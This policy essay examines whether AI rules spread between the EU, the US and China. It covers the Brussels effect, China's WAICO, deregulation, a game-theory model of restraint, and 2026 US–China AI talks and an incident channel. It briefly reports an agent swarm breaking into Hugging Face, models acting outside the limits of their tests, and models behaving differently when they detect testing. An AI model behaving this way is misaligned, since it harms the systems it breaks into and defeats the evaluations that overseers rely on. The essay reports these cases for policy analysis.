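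Rules about training should spread through markets more easily than rules about what users see. Suppose a company's image generator earns $500 million in profit a year outside the EU, and showing EU-required labels there would reduce that by 1%, or $5 million. If turning the labels off outside the EU costs only $200,000 a year, the company will run two versions. But if the EU rule affects how the company trains the model, and training a second model would cost $50 million, the company will accept the $5 million loss and use one model everywhere.

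In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to follow parts of the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems outside the EU as well. They put these systems at 5–15% of the EU's AI market, and thought the effect especially likely for medical devices and some software that manages workers. They saw only a modest chance that companies would extend labels abroad. Extending them would cost little, and companies might look dishonest if they removed them, but removing them would also cost little.

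Company practice since then has been mixed. Anthropic's text watermark apparently covers users everywhere, not just in Europe, while ByteDance does not by default extend China's visible labels to its video generator abroad. Visible labels are easy to switch off by country, but watermarking text requires changing how the model chooses words.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the Brussels effect in the privacy policies of companies that offer language models. It found that these companies still used the terminology of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016. Only one, France's Mistral, explicitly referred to the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because most of the Act did not yet apply and privacy policies are an odd place to look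 for it. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect most likely for rules that will not apply until December 2027.

Few legislatures had copied the EU's AI Act by about 2025, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*. Peru had passed laws that followed it, Brazil and Canada had drafted similar bills, and Norway, which is in the EU's single market but not the EU, was incorporating the Act itself. Switzerland had rejected the Act's approach. South Korea adopted the Act's language of risk and transparency but required no outside inspection before launch and capped fines at 30 million won (about €21,000). The EU can fine companies up to 7% of their worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

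CEPA cites several scholars' explanations for the EU AI Act's limited influence: the Act is hard to understand, it preceded international agreements on AI, and companies must spend heavily before they can sell a high-risk product. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) attributes more influence to the Act and compares its effect on developing countries with that of the GDPR. But it also reports the objection that these countries have different social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. Borrowing a policy despite such differences risks what Dolowitz and Marsh call inappropriate transfer.

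In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) argues that the Brussels effect explains AI regulation less well than it explained privacy regulation. Privacy law dealt with familiar harms and a few dominant internet companies, whereas regulators are unsure what AI will do or which companies will lead. The EU's AI Act also leaves many details open, so other governments have less of a finished model to copy. Crum expects governments to watch one another and borrow selectively, and the EU to learn from others too. The compute threshold fits Crum's account better than the Brussels effect, because the US and the EU chose different numbers and South Korea adopted the American one.

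### Has the Brussels effect reached China?

China has often adapted European laws. Siegmann and Anderljung list its rules on hazardous substances in products, industrial chemicals, genetically modified food and personal data. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives Chinese citizens protections against private companies similar to those in the GDPR. Because of this record, Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to follow the EU on AI, although they did not expect China to limit the state's own use of the technology.

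They also saw that this might not happen, mainly because China had begun to regulate before the EU finished. Crum adds that China seemed less interested in regulatory cooperation after the success of DeepSeek's model in early 2025 increased its confidence.

Chinese companies that sell in Europe must follow EU rules there, and Lenovo has signed the labelling code. This may not change what Chinese users see, because companies often already make separate products for China. The same separation makes a de facto "Beijing effect" difficult, because a foreign company can satisfy Chinese content rules with a Chinese version and leave its other versions unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that Chinese rules might instead spread through Chinese exports, or to governments with similar aims.

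European influence could still enter through a general Chinese AI law. Three groups of Chinese scholars have published drafts, and ChinaFile compares parts of them with EU law. One draft would protect laboratory employees who report a wide range of safety and legal concerns, while the EU Act protects those who report breaches of it. This similarity doesn't prove that the scholars borrowed the idea. There is a precedent for this route. In 2019 a Chinese professor, Zhang Xinbao, led an expert draft of the personal information law and then helped write the official one.

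### Prestige and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Theories of emulation usually concern governments that gain standing by adopting a respected policy. A government can also gain standing when others adopt its policies, and China has made this an aim. In 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

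Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Xi announced it at the conference the next day. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), but Guterres's presence gave it some of the UN's prestige.

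Nine more countries had joined by mid-August (Stanciuc (2026), *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first member to ratify it and would work to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

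WAICO's membership terms are undemanding. Sytnik (2026) reports in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("Intellectual majority") that each member has one vote and that the council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian uses of AI. Its agreement also promises open participation regardless of a country's values or system of government, according to Developing Telecoms. A country can therefore join without admiring China's AI rules, so the number of members is a poor measure of how many countries will adopt them. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* adds that the founders had not settled the organisation's leadership and governance when it opened.

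Many WAICO members probably care more about access to technology than about safety rules. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China plans some 5,000 training opportunities through forums it leads or has a major role in. It argues that China's bid to set rules would gain little support without its models, which are cheap to run and can be downloaded and modified. Users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

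The same incentive could weaken China's offer. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download their models' weights. If China restricted downloads, fewer foreigners would use the models, and WAICO would have less to offer.

Prestige also affects what China signs. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and the EU's members endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign. China gained a reputation for cooperation without having to impose new rules on its companies. Creating a counterpart to the AI safety institutes brought it a similar benefit. Leaders who want credit for responsible AI have reason to adopt the forms and vocabulary of foreign safety policy, but they may get that credit before anyone checks what they do in practice.

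No major Western democracy has joined WAICO, and in September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Stanciuc reports that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the Chinese and American camps. If countries have to choose, officials may find it harder to borrow a useful Chinese rule without seeming to take China's side.

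### The argument that regulation hands China the race

American opponents of regulation often say that rules would slow their own companies while China pressed ahead. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter article from about 2023, collects earlier examples. In a debate on privacy, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that without room to innovate in areas like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, said of AI that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation".

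Schmidt was wrong about China, which already regulated recommendation algorithms and was extending its rules to synthetic media. Navigating AI Risks cites the algorithm rules, the draft rules on generative AI and the wider 2021 crackdown that cut technology companies' market value by about $1 trillion. Chinese leaders were evidently willing to impose large costs on the industry for political reasons.

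China's rules are a weaker argument against people who oppose limits on frontier development, because they mostly concern the output of public services and don't cover models that a company keeps for its own research. China has regulated chatbots and still produced strong models. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on one index, behind two Claude models. But nobody knows how much faster Chinese companies would have progressed without the rules, or how they would cope with compulsory limits on dangerous capabilities.

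The newsletter also argued that the American lead was large enough for Congress to take time over safeguards. That argument is weaker now. Global Times cites Stanford University figures showing that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in the Arena ratings, in which users compare models' answers. Estimates of DeepSeek's lag that spring ranged from two to eight months.

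A rule's effect on that lead depends on what it delays. If the US government used the full 30 days of access that the June 2026 order allows, and every American company lost 30 days of progress, they would lose about an eighth of an eight-month lead or half of a two-month one. But a company can keep training its next model while officials test the current one, so the actual loss should be much smaller. A rule that stopped training for a month would cause a loss closer to the full 30 days.

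People who make the race argument do not always oppose regulation. Chuck Schumer wanted to keep China from getting ahead and to ensure "safety and protection". Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and promised to cut onerous rules. Yet it contained only three substantive references to China, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* points out. China's own plan, published days later, called for stronger "policy and regulatory coordination". Each government described the competition in a way that suited the policy it wanted.

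American politicians can cite China in arguments about AI policy without describing its rules accurately. According to Roytburg, Trump wrote before meeting Xi in September 2026 that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". At the time, China required companies to label AI-generated content and submit public chatbots for testing. An American who believed that China shared Trump's hands-off approach would have little reason to study its rules.

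### When Chinese origin is a liability

Some American officials treat a product's Chinese origin as a risk in itself. The October 2026 order against DeepSeek also barred civilian agencies from buying its products, citing risks to data and supply chains (Global Times). Private companies have been more willing to use Chinese technology. Microsoft offers a DeepSeek model to its cloud customers, and Amazon offers Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

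These security measures apply to software and services. A congressional aide can read a Chinese regulation without sending any data to Beijing, so the official reasons for removing DeepSeek do not apply to borrowing policy ideas. The measures may still discourage borrowing politically, because an aide who recommended a Chinese-style filing system would have to defend it to lawmakers already worried about Chinese models. No study has measured that effect on AI policy, but Quinn and Toyoda's study of capital markets shows that foreign politics can hold a policy back.

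A Chinese idea would have a better chance in Washington if it arrived through an international standard, an American company or a friendly government. That would make its Chinese origin less obvious, but also harder for researchers to trace. One contributor to ChinaFile argues that other governments can learn from China which regulatory tools work, even if their goals differ. For example, an American regulator might reject the aims of China's chatbot tests but still want to know how testers stop companies from passing by making models refuse too many questions.

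Rivals may copy each other's restrictions more readily than their safety rules. China has reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to model weights, after years of American controls on advanced chips. Chinese officials may have borrowed the idea from those controls, or they may simply want to protect valuable technology. The reports do not give the officials' reasons.

### Does deregulation spread too?

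Governments that compete for investment may also copy decisions to loosen or delay rules. From January 2025 to June 2026, all four governments took a step in that direction:

- On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order.
- In February 2025 The Guardian reported that British ministers had postponed their AI bill.
- In 2025 China's State Council left a draft general AI law out of its annual legislative plan, after listing one in 2023 and 2024.
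- In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act through the digital omnibus. The Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and member governments gave final approval by the end of the month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

The omnibus delayed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and set August 2028 for other high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) says it kept the main duties on risk management, data and human oversight. The omnibus also banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes both simpler obligations for small organisations and wider restrictions on harmful uses. In *A Frozen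 Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels has only gained time.

The order of events fits the idea that Washington's decision spread to London and Brussels. Testing that idea means asking whether each government would have acted anyway. If competition was the cause, later governments should have watched earlier ones, loosened rules that affect where companies invest, and changed course when their competitors did.

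Fear of a rival's progress can lead a government to deregulate even when the rival is regulating. Competition with China was part of the argument for repealing Biden's AI order, but China had not loosened its own rules first, and Trump had no other government's repeal to copy. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, and the change of president is enough to explain the timing.

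Britain provides the best evidence that deregulation spread, because ministers there reportedly delayed the bill over both American policy and competition for investment. They could also have had domestic reasons, but no comparable report gives one.

In the EU, foreign and domestic pressure overlapped. Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) blames the "AI race" narrative, but also mentions heavy lobbying by industry and member states. Crum also cites both American pressure and demands from European companies and politicians. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late too, which was a reason to delay the rules regardless of what Washington did. Competition probably increased support for the omnibus, but some postponement would have been likely anyway. Bradford predicted in 2014 that any limits on the EU's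 regulatory power would probably come from inside the EU.

China fits the pattern least well. It delayed a general AI law but did not deregulate AI as a whole. Its agencies kept issuing narrower rules after the State Council dropped the law from its plan, and the labelling rules took effect that September. A general law might have forced ministries to settle disputes over powers and legal liability that separate measures let them avoid. DeepSeek's success may also have made leaders less willing to add broad new duties. No public document connects the decision to drop the law to Trump's revocation.

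Deregulation therefore seems to have spread mainly among Western governments. This fits Simmons and colleagues' theory that countries follow their close economic competitors. A laboratory might leave Britain for California, but few American or European companies would move their research to Shanghai because China had postponed a law.

In 2026 several governments moved back towards regulation. California's frontier law took effect in January. In June, Trump signed an order on voluntary testing after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials. The EU's labelling rules and its power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect in August. In China, agencies issued opinions on AI agents, and the standards committee published a third version of its safety framework.

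A frightening new capability pushed Washington towards more testing even as America's lead over China narrowed. If competition with China had been the main influence on American policy, the narrowing lead should have led to even looser rules. The move towards testing is modest, however, because an American company that fears losing time to a Chinese competitor can still refuse to take part.

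## Do similar rules help rivals act together against catastrophic risks?

By late 2026, American and Chinese officials both had ways to examine some AI models before public release. Each country also had reason to care about the other's models, because an AI-enabled catastrophe could cross borders.

Both countries would be safer if both held back their most dangerous models until they had good safeguards. But each fears that the other would use the time to get ahead. Similar rules could help them hold back together, or could make the two governments look closer than they are.

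### How similar rules could help

Similar rules can make it easier for rivals to negotiate an agreement. Suppose two governments want to stop companies from releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. They must decide which models to test, how to test them, who counts as a novice and how much help is too much. If both already use similar tests and thresholds, they have less to settle.

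Agreeing on even basic terms can take effort. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo expected American and Chinese officials to start their September 2026 talks with questions such as what defines a frontier model. California and New York define a frontier model by the computation used in training, while China's filing rules have no such threshold. Shanghai AI Lab uses the American term "AI R&D" for a different risk.

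Rules can also help governments judge each other's intentions. A government that imposes expensive safety rules on its own companies gives its rival some reason to think it takes the danger seriously. A rule that costs companies little is weaker evidence, because a government that intended to race would adopt it too. China's labelling rule, for example, is compatible with almost any policy on frontier models. American officials would learn much more about Beijing's intentions if it ordered DeepSeek to withhold a model that had failed a test for biological weapons.

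Two governments with similar rules may also be able to restrain themselves without a treaty. Each could set the same limit on its companies and keep it for as long as the other did. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev used parallel announcements to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. This approach avoids the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate, but each side has to see that the other's rule works. At present, neither government can see much of how the other's AI rules work. The White House has not published its testing framework, and China's internet regulator publishes only the filings that companies complete.

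### A game of restraint

How much these benefits are worth depends on what a government would gain by racing while its rival held back. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this. Two governments each choose whether to restrain or race. The table gives one government's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government restrains | 4 | 0 |
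| Government races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival restrains, the government does better by restraining too. But if it restrains alone, it gets the worst result. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth

3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2.

Restraint does at least as well as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, or when *p* is at least 2/3. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

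In this game, similar rules can help by raising *p*. Suppose officials think the rival is equally likely to restrain or race. They will race, because restraint is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5. The rival then adopts a safety rule that a government intending to restrain is twice as likely to adopt as one that isn't. The odds of restraint rise from 1:1 to 2:1, so *p* reaches 2/3, which is just enough to justify restraint. If the rival had adopted a labelling duty instead, *p* would have stayed close to 0.5.

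Better monitoring could reduce how much the government needs to trust its rival. If the government found out early that the rival was racing, it could respond sooner and lose less. Raising the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, for example, lowers the required *p* from 2/3 to 1/2.

If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3 in the original table, the expected value of racing would be 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible value of *p*. The government would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it. Two governments could have identical tests, use the same vocabulary and believe everything they told each other, and both would still race.

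Governments may do better if they face the same choice repeatedly. In the second version, a government that breaks a pattern of mutual restraint gains 1 immediately (5 instead of 4). If its rival then races for ever, the government loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Let *d* be the value it places on the next round relative to the present one. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 1 ≤ 2d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 1/3. But repetition sustains restraint only if each side can detect cheating and one round of racing does not decide the contest.

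The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower frontier development, but he had also written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Both governments at first suspected that calls for restraint were meant to help their rival. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States.

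Alarm can change the payoffs. If leaders became convinced that a country racing alone could also lose control of its models, they might value racing alone at 3 instead of 5. The game would again be a stag hunt, and trust would matter. Shared tests could contribute to this change if both governments believed the results, but similar laws alone would not.

### Shared words, different dangers

Most of the rules that look alike in China and the West have little to do with catastrophic risks. Labels, registers and China's compulsory chatbot tests mostly deal with other problems. The main exception is testing for dangerous capabilities, which is mostly voluntary in China. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes does not test models.

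The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both safety and security. English speakers often use "safety" for accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. Chinese writers can add a qualifier, but official documents often leave it out. Translators usually translate *anquan* as "safety" in the title of the national committee's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control, but as "security" in the title of the chatbot-testing standard, which begins with subversion and separatism.

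If officials from the two countries agreed to exchange information about AI *anquan*, the Americans might expect reports about models that evade their developers. The Chinese might also have in mind leaked data, foreign attacks or politically dangerous content, since the word covers all of these.

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure such differences in official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Joe Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used semantic network analysis, which treats words as points and connects those that often appear near each other, in this case within the same 15-word window. They counted set phrases such as "high risk" as single terms.

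To score each pair of terms, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = ln[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −ln P(x, y).

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term *x*, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. Guo and Zhang removed most weak connections, then looked for the terms with the most connections and for those connected to other well-connected terms.

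| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most connections | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* |
| Term best connected to other central terms | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
| Term most closely tied to safety | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability". In their view, the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, so technical adjustments alone cannot align their rules.

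The Chinese results fit what the rules require. "Evaluation" and "filing" were also among the five terms most closely tied to *anquan*, and labelling was among the best-connected terms. But some of the numbers are too small to support such a broad conclusion. A word in the middle of a text falls within 15 overlapping windows. "Robustness" appeared in only 15 American windows, 14 of which also contained "safety", so the top American result probably comes from a single sentence. "Stability" appeared in 135 Chinese windows, which means it was used about nine times. The European result rests on more data, with "health" in 975 windows, though the AI Act repeats the stock phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" many times.

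The published scores imply a total of only about 2,000 windows for the United States, compared with 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China. Biden's order alone has nearly 20,000 words, so Guo and Zhang must have filtered out or omitted much of the text. The documents also differ in kind. A detailed product law will use different words from a diplomatic initiative even if the governments behind them agree.

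Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may not match what officials do, that they studied only three governments, and that the vocabulary could change after 2025. Their warning about shared words is sound, but it does not rule out cooperation. Two governments can regulate AI for different reasons and still agree on a narrow subject that both can describe, such as who may order the launch of a nuclear missile.

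### Where researchers see room to cooperate

Two studies from 2025 looked for such subjects. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. They classified the risks each document mentioned and the ways it proposed to manage them, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

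They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including worries about transparency and reliability and support for consulting many kinds of stakeholders, and concluded that these were promising subjects for official talks. This is evidence that the two countries have things to discuss, but the overlaps mostly concern ordinary problems with AI. A government can support reliable software and wide consultation without giving up anything in a race. Documents also show more about what governments and companies are willing to say than about what they would accept in an agreement.

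*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues) examines how joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It also reviews why countries have cooperated on strategic technologies in the past, uses current US–China cooperation on AI as a case study, and compares areas of safety research.

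They judged that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Verification mechanisms are ways to check whether a developer or a country is keeping a promise, ideally without revealing its secrets. Shared protocols are agreed procedures for tasks such as running a test or responding to an incident. In the game above, verification would help a government detect a racing rival, and protocols would make bargaining easier.

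This was a structured judgement by experts, not an experiment, so it cannot show that rivals would accept such projects or that the projects would work. The two studies also share an author, so they are not fully independent. Siddiqui and colleagues identify subjects on which the two countries already use similar language, whereas Bucknall and colleagues ask what the countries could safely do together. The countries can use similar language on a subject that is useless for preventing catastrophe, and cooperation may still be worth pursuing where their language differs.

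Washington's 2026 proposal to exchange testing methods fits the second study's advice fairly well, if officials share procedures and not the detailed results of weapons tests. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) recommended a similar, modest exchange of technical practices on subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons, without a negotiated agreement and with export controls left out of the talks.

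### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, as Fudan University recounts. The two sides issued no joint statement. American officials said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round followed under Biden. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Geneva meeting stalled and advise both governments to send senior officials and real technical experts.

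Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima that November. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This remains the clearest joint commitment on AI and catastrophe, but it is very narrow. It doesn't cover the use of AI to detect an attack or to advise a president who has minutes to respond. It also includes no means of verification.

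None of the four policy instruments explains this commitment. Labels, civilian registers and chatbot tests do not cover nuclear command systems. A better explanation is that neither leader would gain much by letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war, so neither had to give up an advantage.

Talks resumed under Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted at the time that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in public remarks.

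Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called an exchange during the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. Holding the dialogue under that mechanism gave it regular meetings and powerful sponsors. It also tied a subject that needs technical expertise to negotiations about tariffs.

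After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes their statements, which are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" and China's State Council wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's version of the agreement did not use it. The governments evidently could agree on a channel without sharing a name for the technology, but they will need common definitions to use the channel.

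They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is not specifically about AI. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted to continue the AI dialogue but considered the United Nations the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

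The plan to exchange testing practices comes from the American side. In a speech at a dinner on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner, but *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report by the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), attributes the testing proposal only to Bessent. Xie spoke more generally about cooperation on trade, technology and culture.

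Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's claim but do not confirm it.

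Bessent also described the commitment in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that no major military operation should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. "Involved" is vague too, since it covers an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

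| | Reported by both governments | Reported by one government |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed AI risks | US: concern about Chinese misuse. China: objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing comparable |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | China: formal announcement of a dialogue, which American officials confirmed only informally |
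| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | US: agreement on the term "super intelligence" |
| Around the Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | No matching new commitment on AI | US: an expected exchange of testing practices, and human involvement in military decisions |

The right-hand column does not show that anyone lied. Governments often leave things out of short summaries, and Chinese officials may have agreed to more in private than they wanted to publish. But a commitment that only one side has described is harder to enforce, because the other side can later say it never accepted those terms.

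### What would happen after an alert?

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026) that it could become the first US–China mechanism designed for AI crises. Sun thinks the two countries don't need strategic trust to begin, because they can start from shared weaknesses.

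In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. If a similar swarm had broken into a Chinese hospital network, Chinese defenders would have seen an attack from an American company's systems and might have suspected the US government. A prompt message from Washington, sent through a channel between the two governments, could have explained that the break-in was an accident and helped the hospital stop it.

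But OpenAI would first have to notice the problem and tell the US government, and Lim and Kok point out that the proposal does not involve private companies. Domestic reporting rules could fill part of this gap. But the deadlines in California (usually 15 days) and New York (72 hours) are too long for a crisis that unfolds in hours, and under neither law does the report go to the federal officials who would use the channel. China's cybersecurity rules, which are not specific to AI, give most network operators no more than four hours to report a serious incident.

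Similar rules could help rivals most in sharing information about AI incidents. If both governments required developers to report the same kinds of incident quickly, each would have reports to share and a reasonable idea of what its rival ought to share. They would not have to agree about political content or regulate AI for the same reasons.

Just before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments' public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

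A channel is also useless if nobody answers. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if someone answers, they have to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had launched a cyberattack might falsely claim that an AI agent had acted by itself. A telephone line gives the recipient no way to check such a claim, though verification research could eventually help.

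### Did similar rules or shared alarm come first?

Similar rules do not seem to be enough to bring rivals together. The rules became more alike between the Geneva meeting and early 2026, as China created its counterpart to the Western safety institutes and Shanghai AI Lab adapted Western testing methods, yet the official dialogue lapsed. *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that new talks would be the first of Trump's second term.

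The timing of the agreement fits alarm better than similar rules as an explanation. *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up* (2026), an article from The Hill copied by QOSHE, reported just before the Beijing summit that models like Anthropic's Mythos were forcing the White House to rethink its AI policy. Several incidents followed that summer, and the governments agreed on the incident channel in September.

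The alarm was about both American and Chinese models. The German Marshall Fund lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot that had acted outside the limits of their tests. Chinese officials had reason to worry about accidents at home as well as abroad. A similar sequence occurred in the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

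Another possible explanation is that relations were improving. The AI talks took place alongside negotiations to reduce tariffs, and Trump and Xi wanted their summits to produce results. The Geneva round had also followed a summit meant to calm relations. But Trump and Xi did not announce an AI dialogue when they eased their trade war in South Korea in October 2025. Better relations probably made talks possible, and the new models and incidents gave officials a reason to put AI on the agenda. No published record from the negotiations shows how much weight either government gave to each factor.

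Similar rules may matter more once talks are under way. American and Chinese officials can compare methods of testing models before release only because both countries now have such methods. The tests cover different risks, but testers in both countries face some of the same technical problems, such as models that behave differently when they detect a test.

So far, the two governments have agreed mainly on measures that would not set either of them back much in the race. A country loses little by warning its rival about an accident, and probably gains nothing by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Bessent made a similar distinction when he said the commitment on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead over China.

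*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The rivalry has continued alongside the dialogue. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, which China denied. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain the improved relationship.

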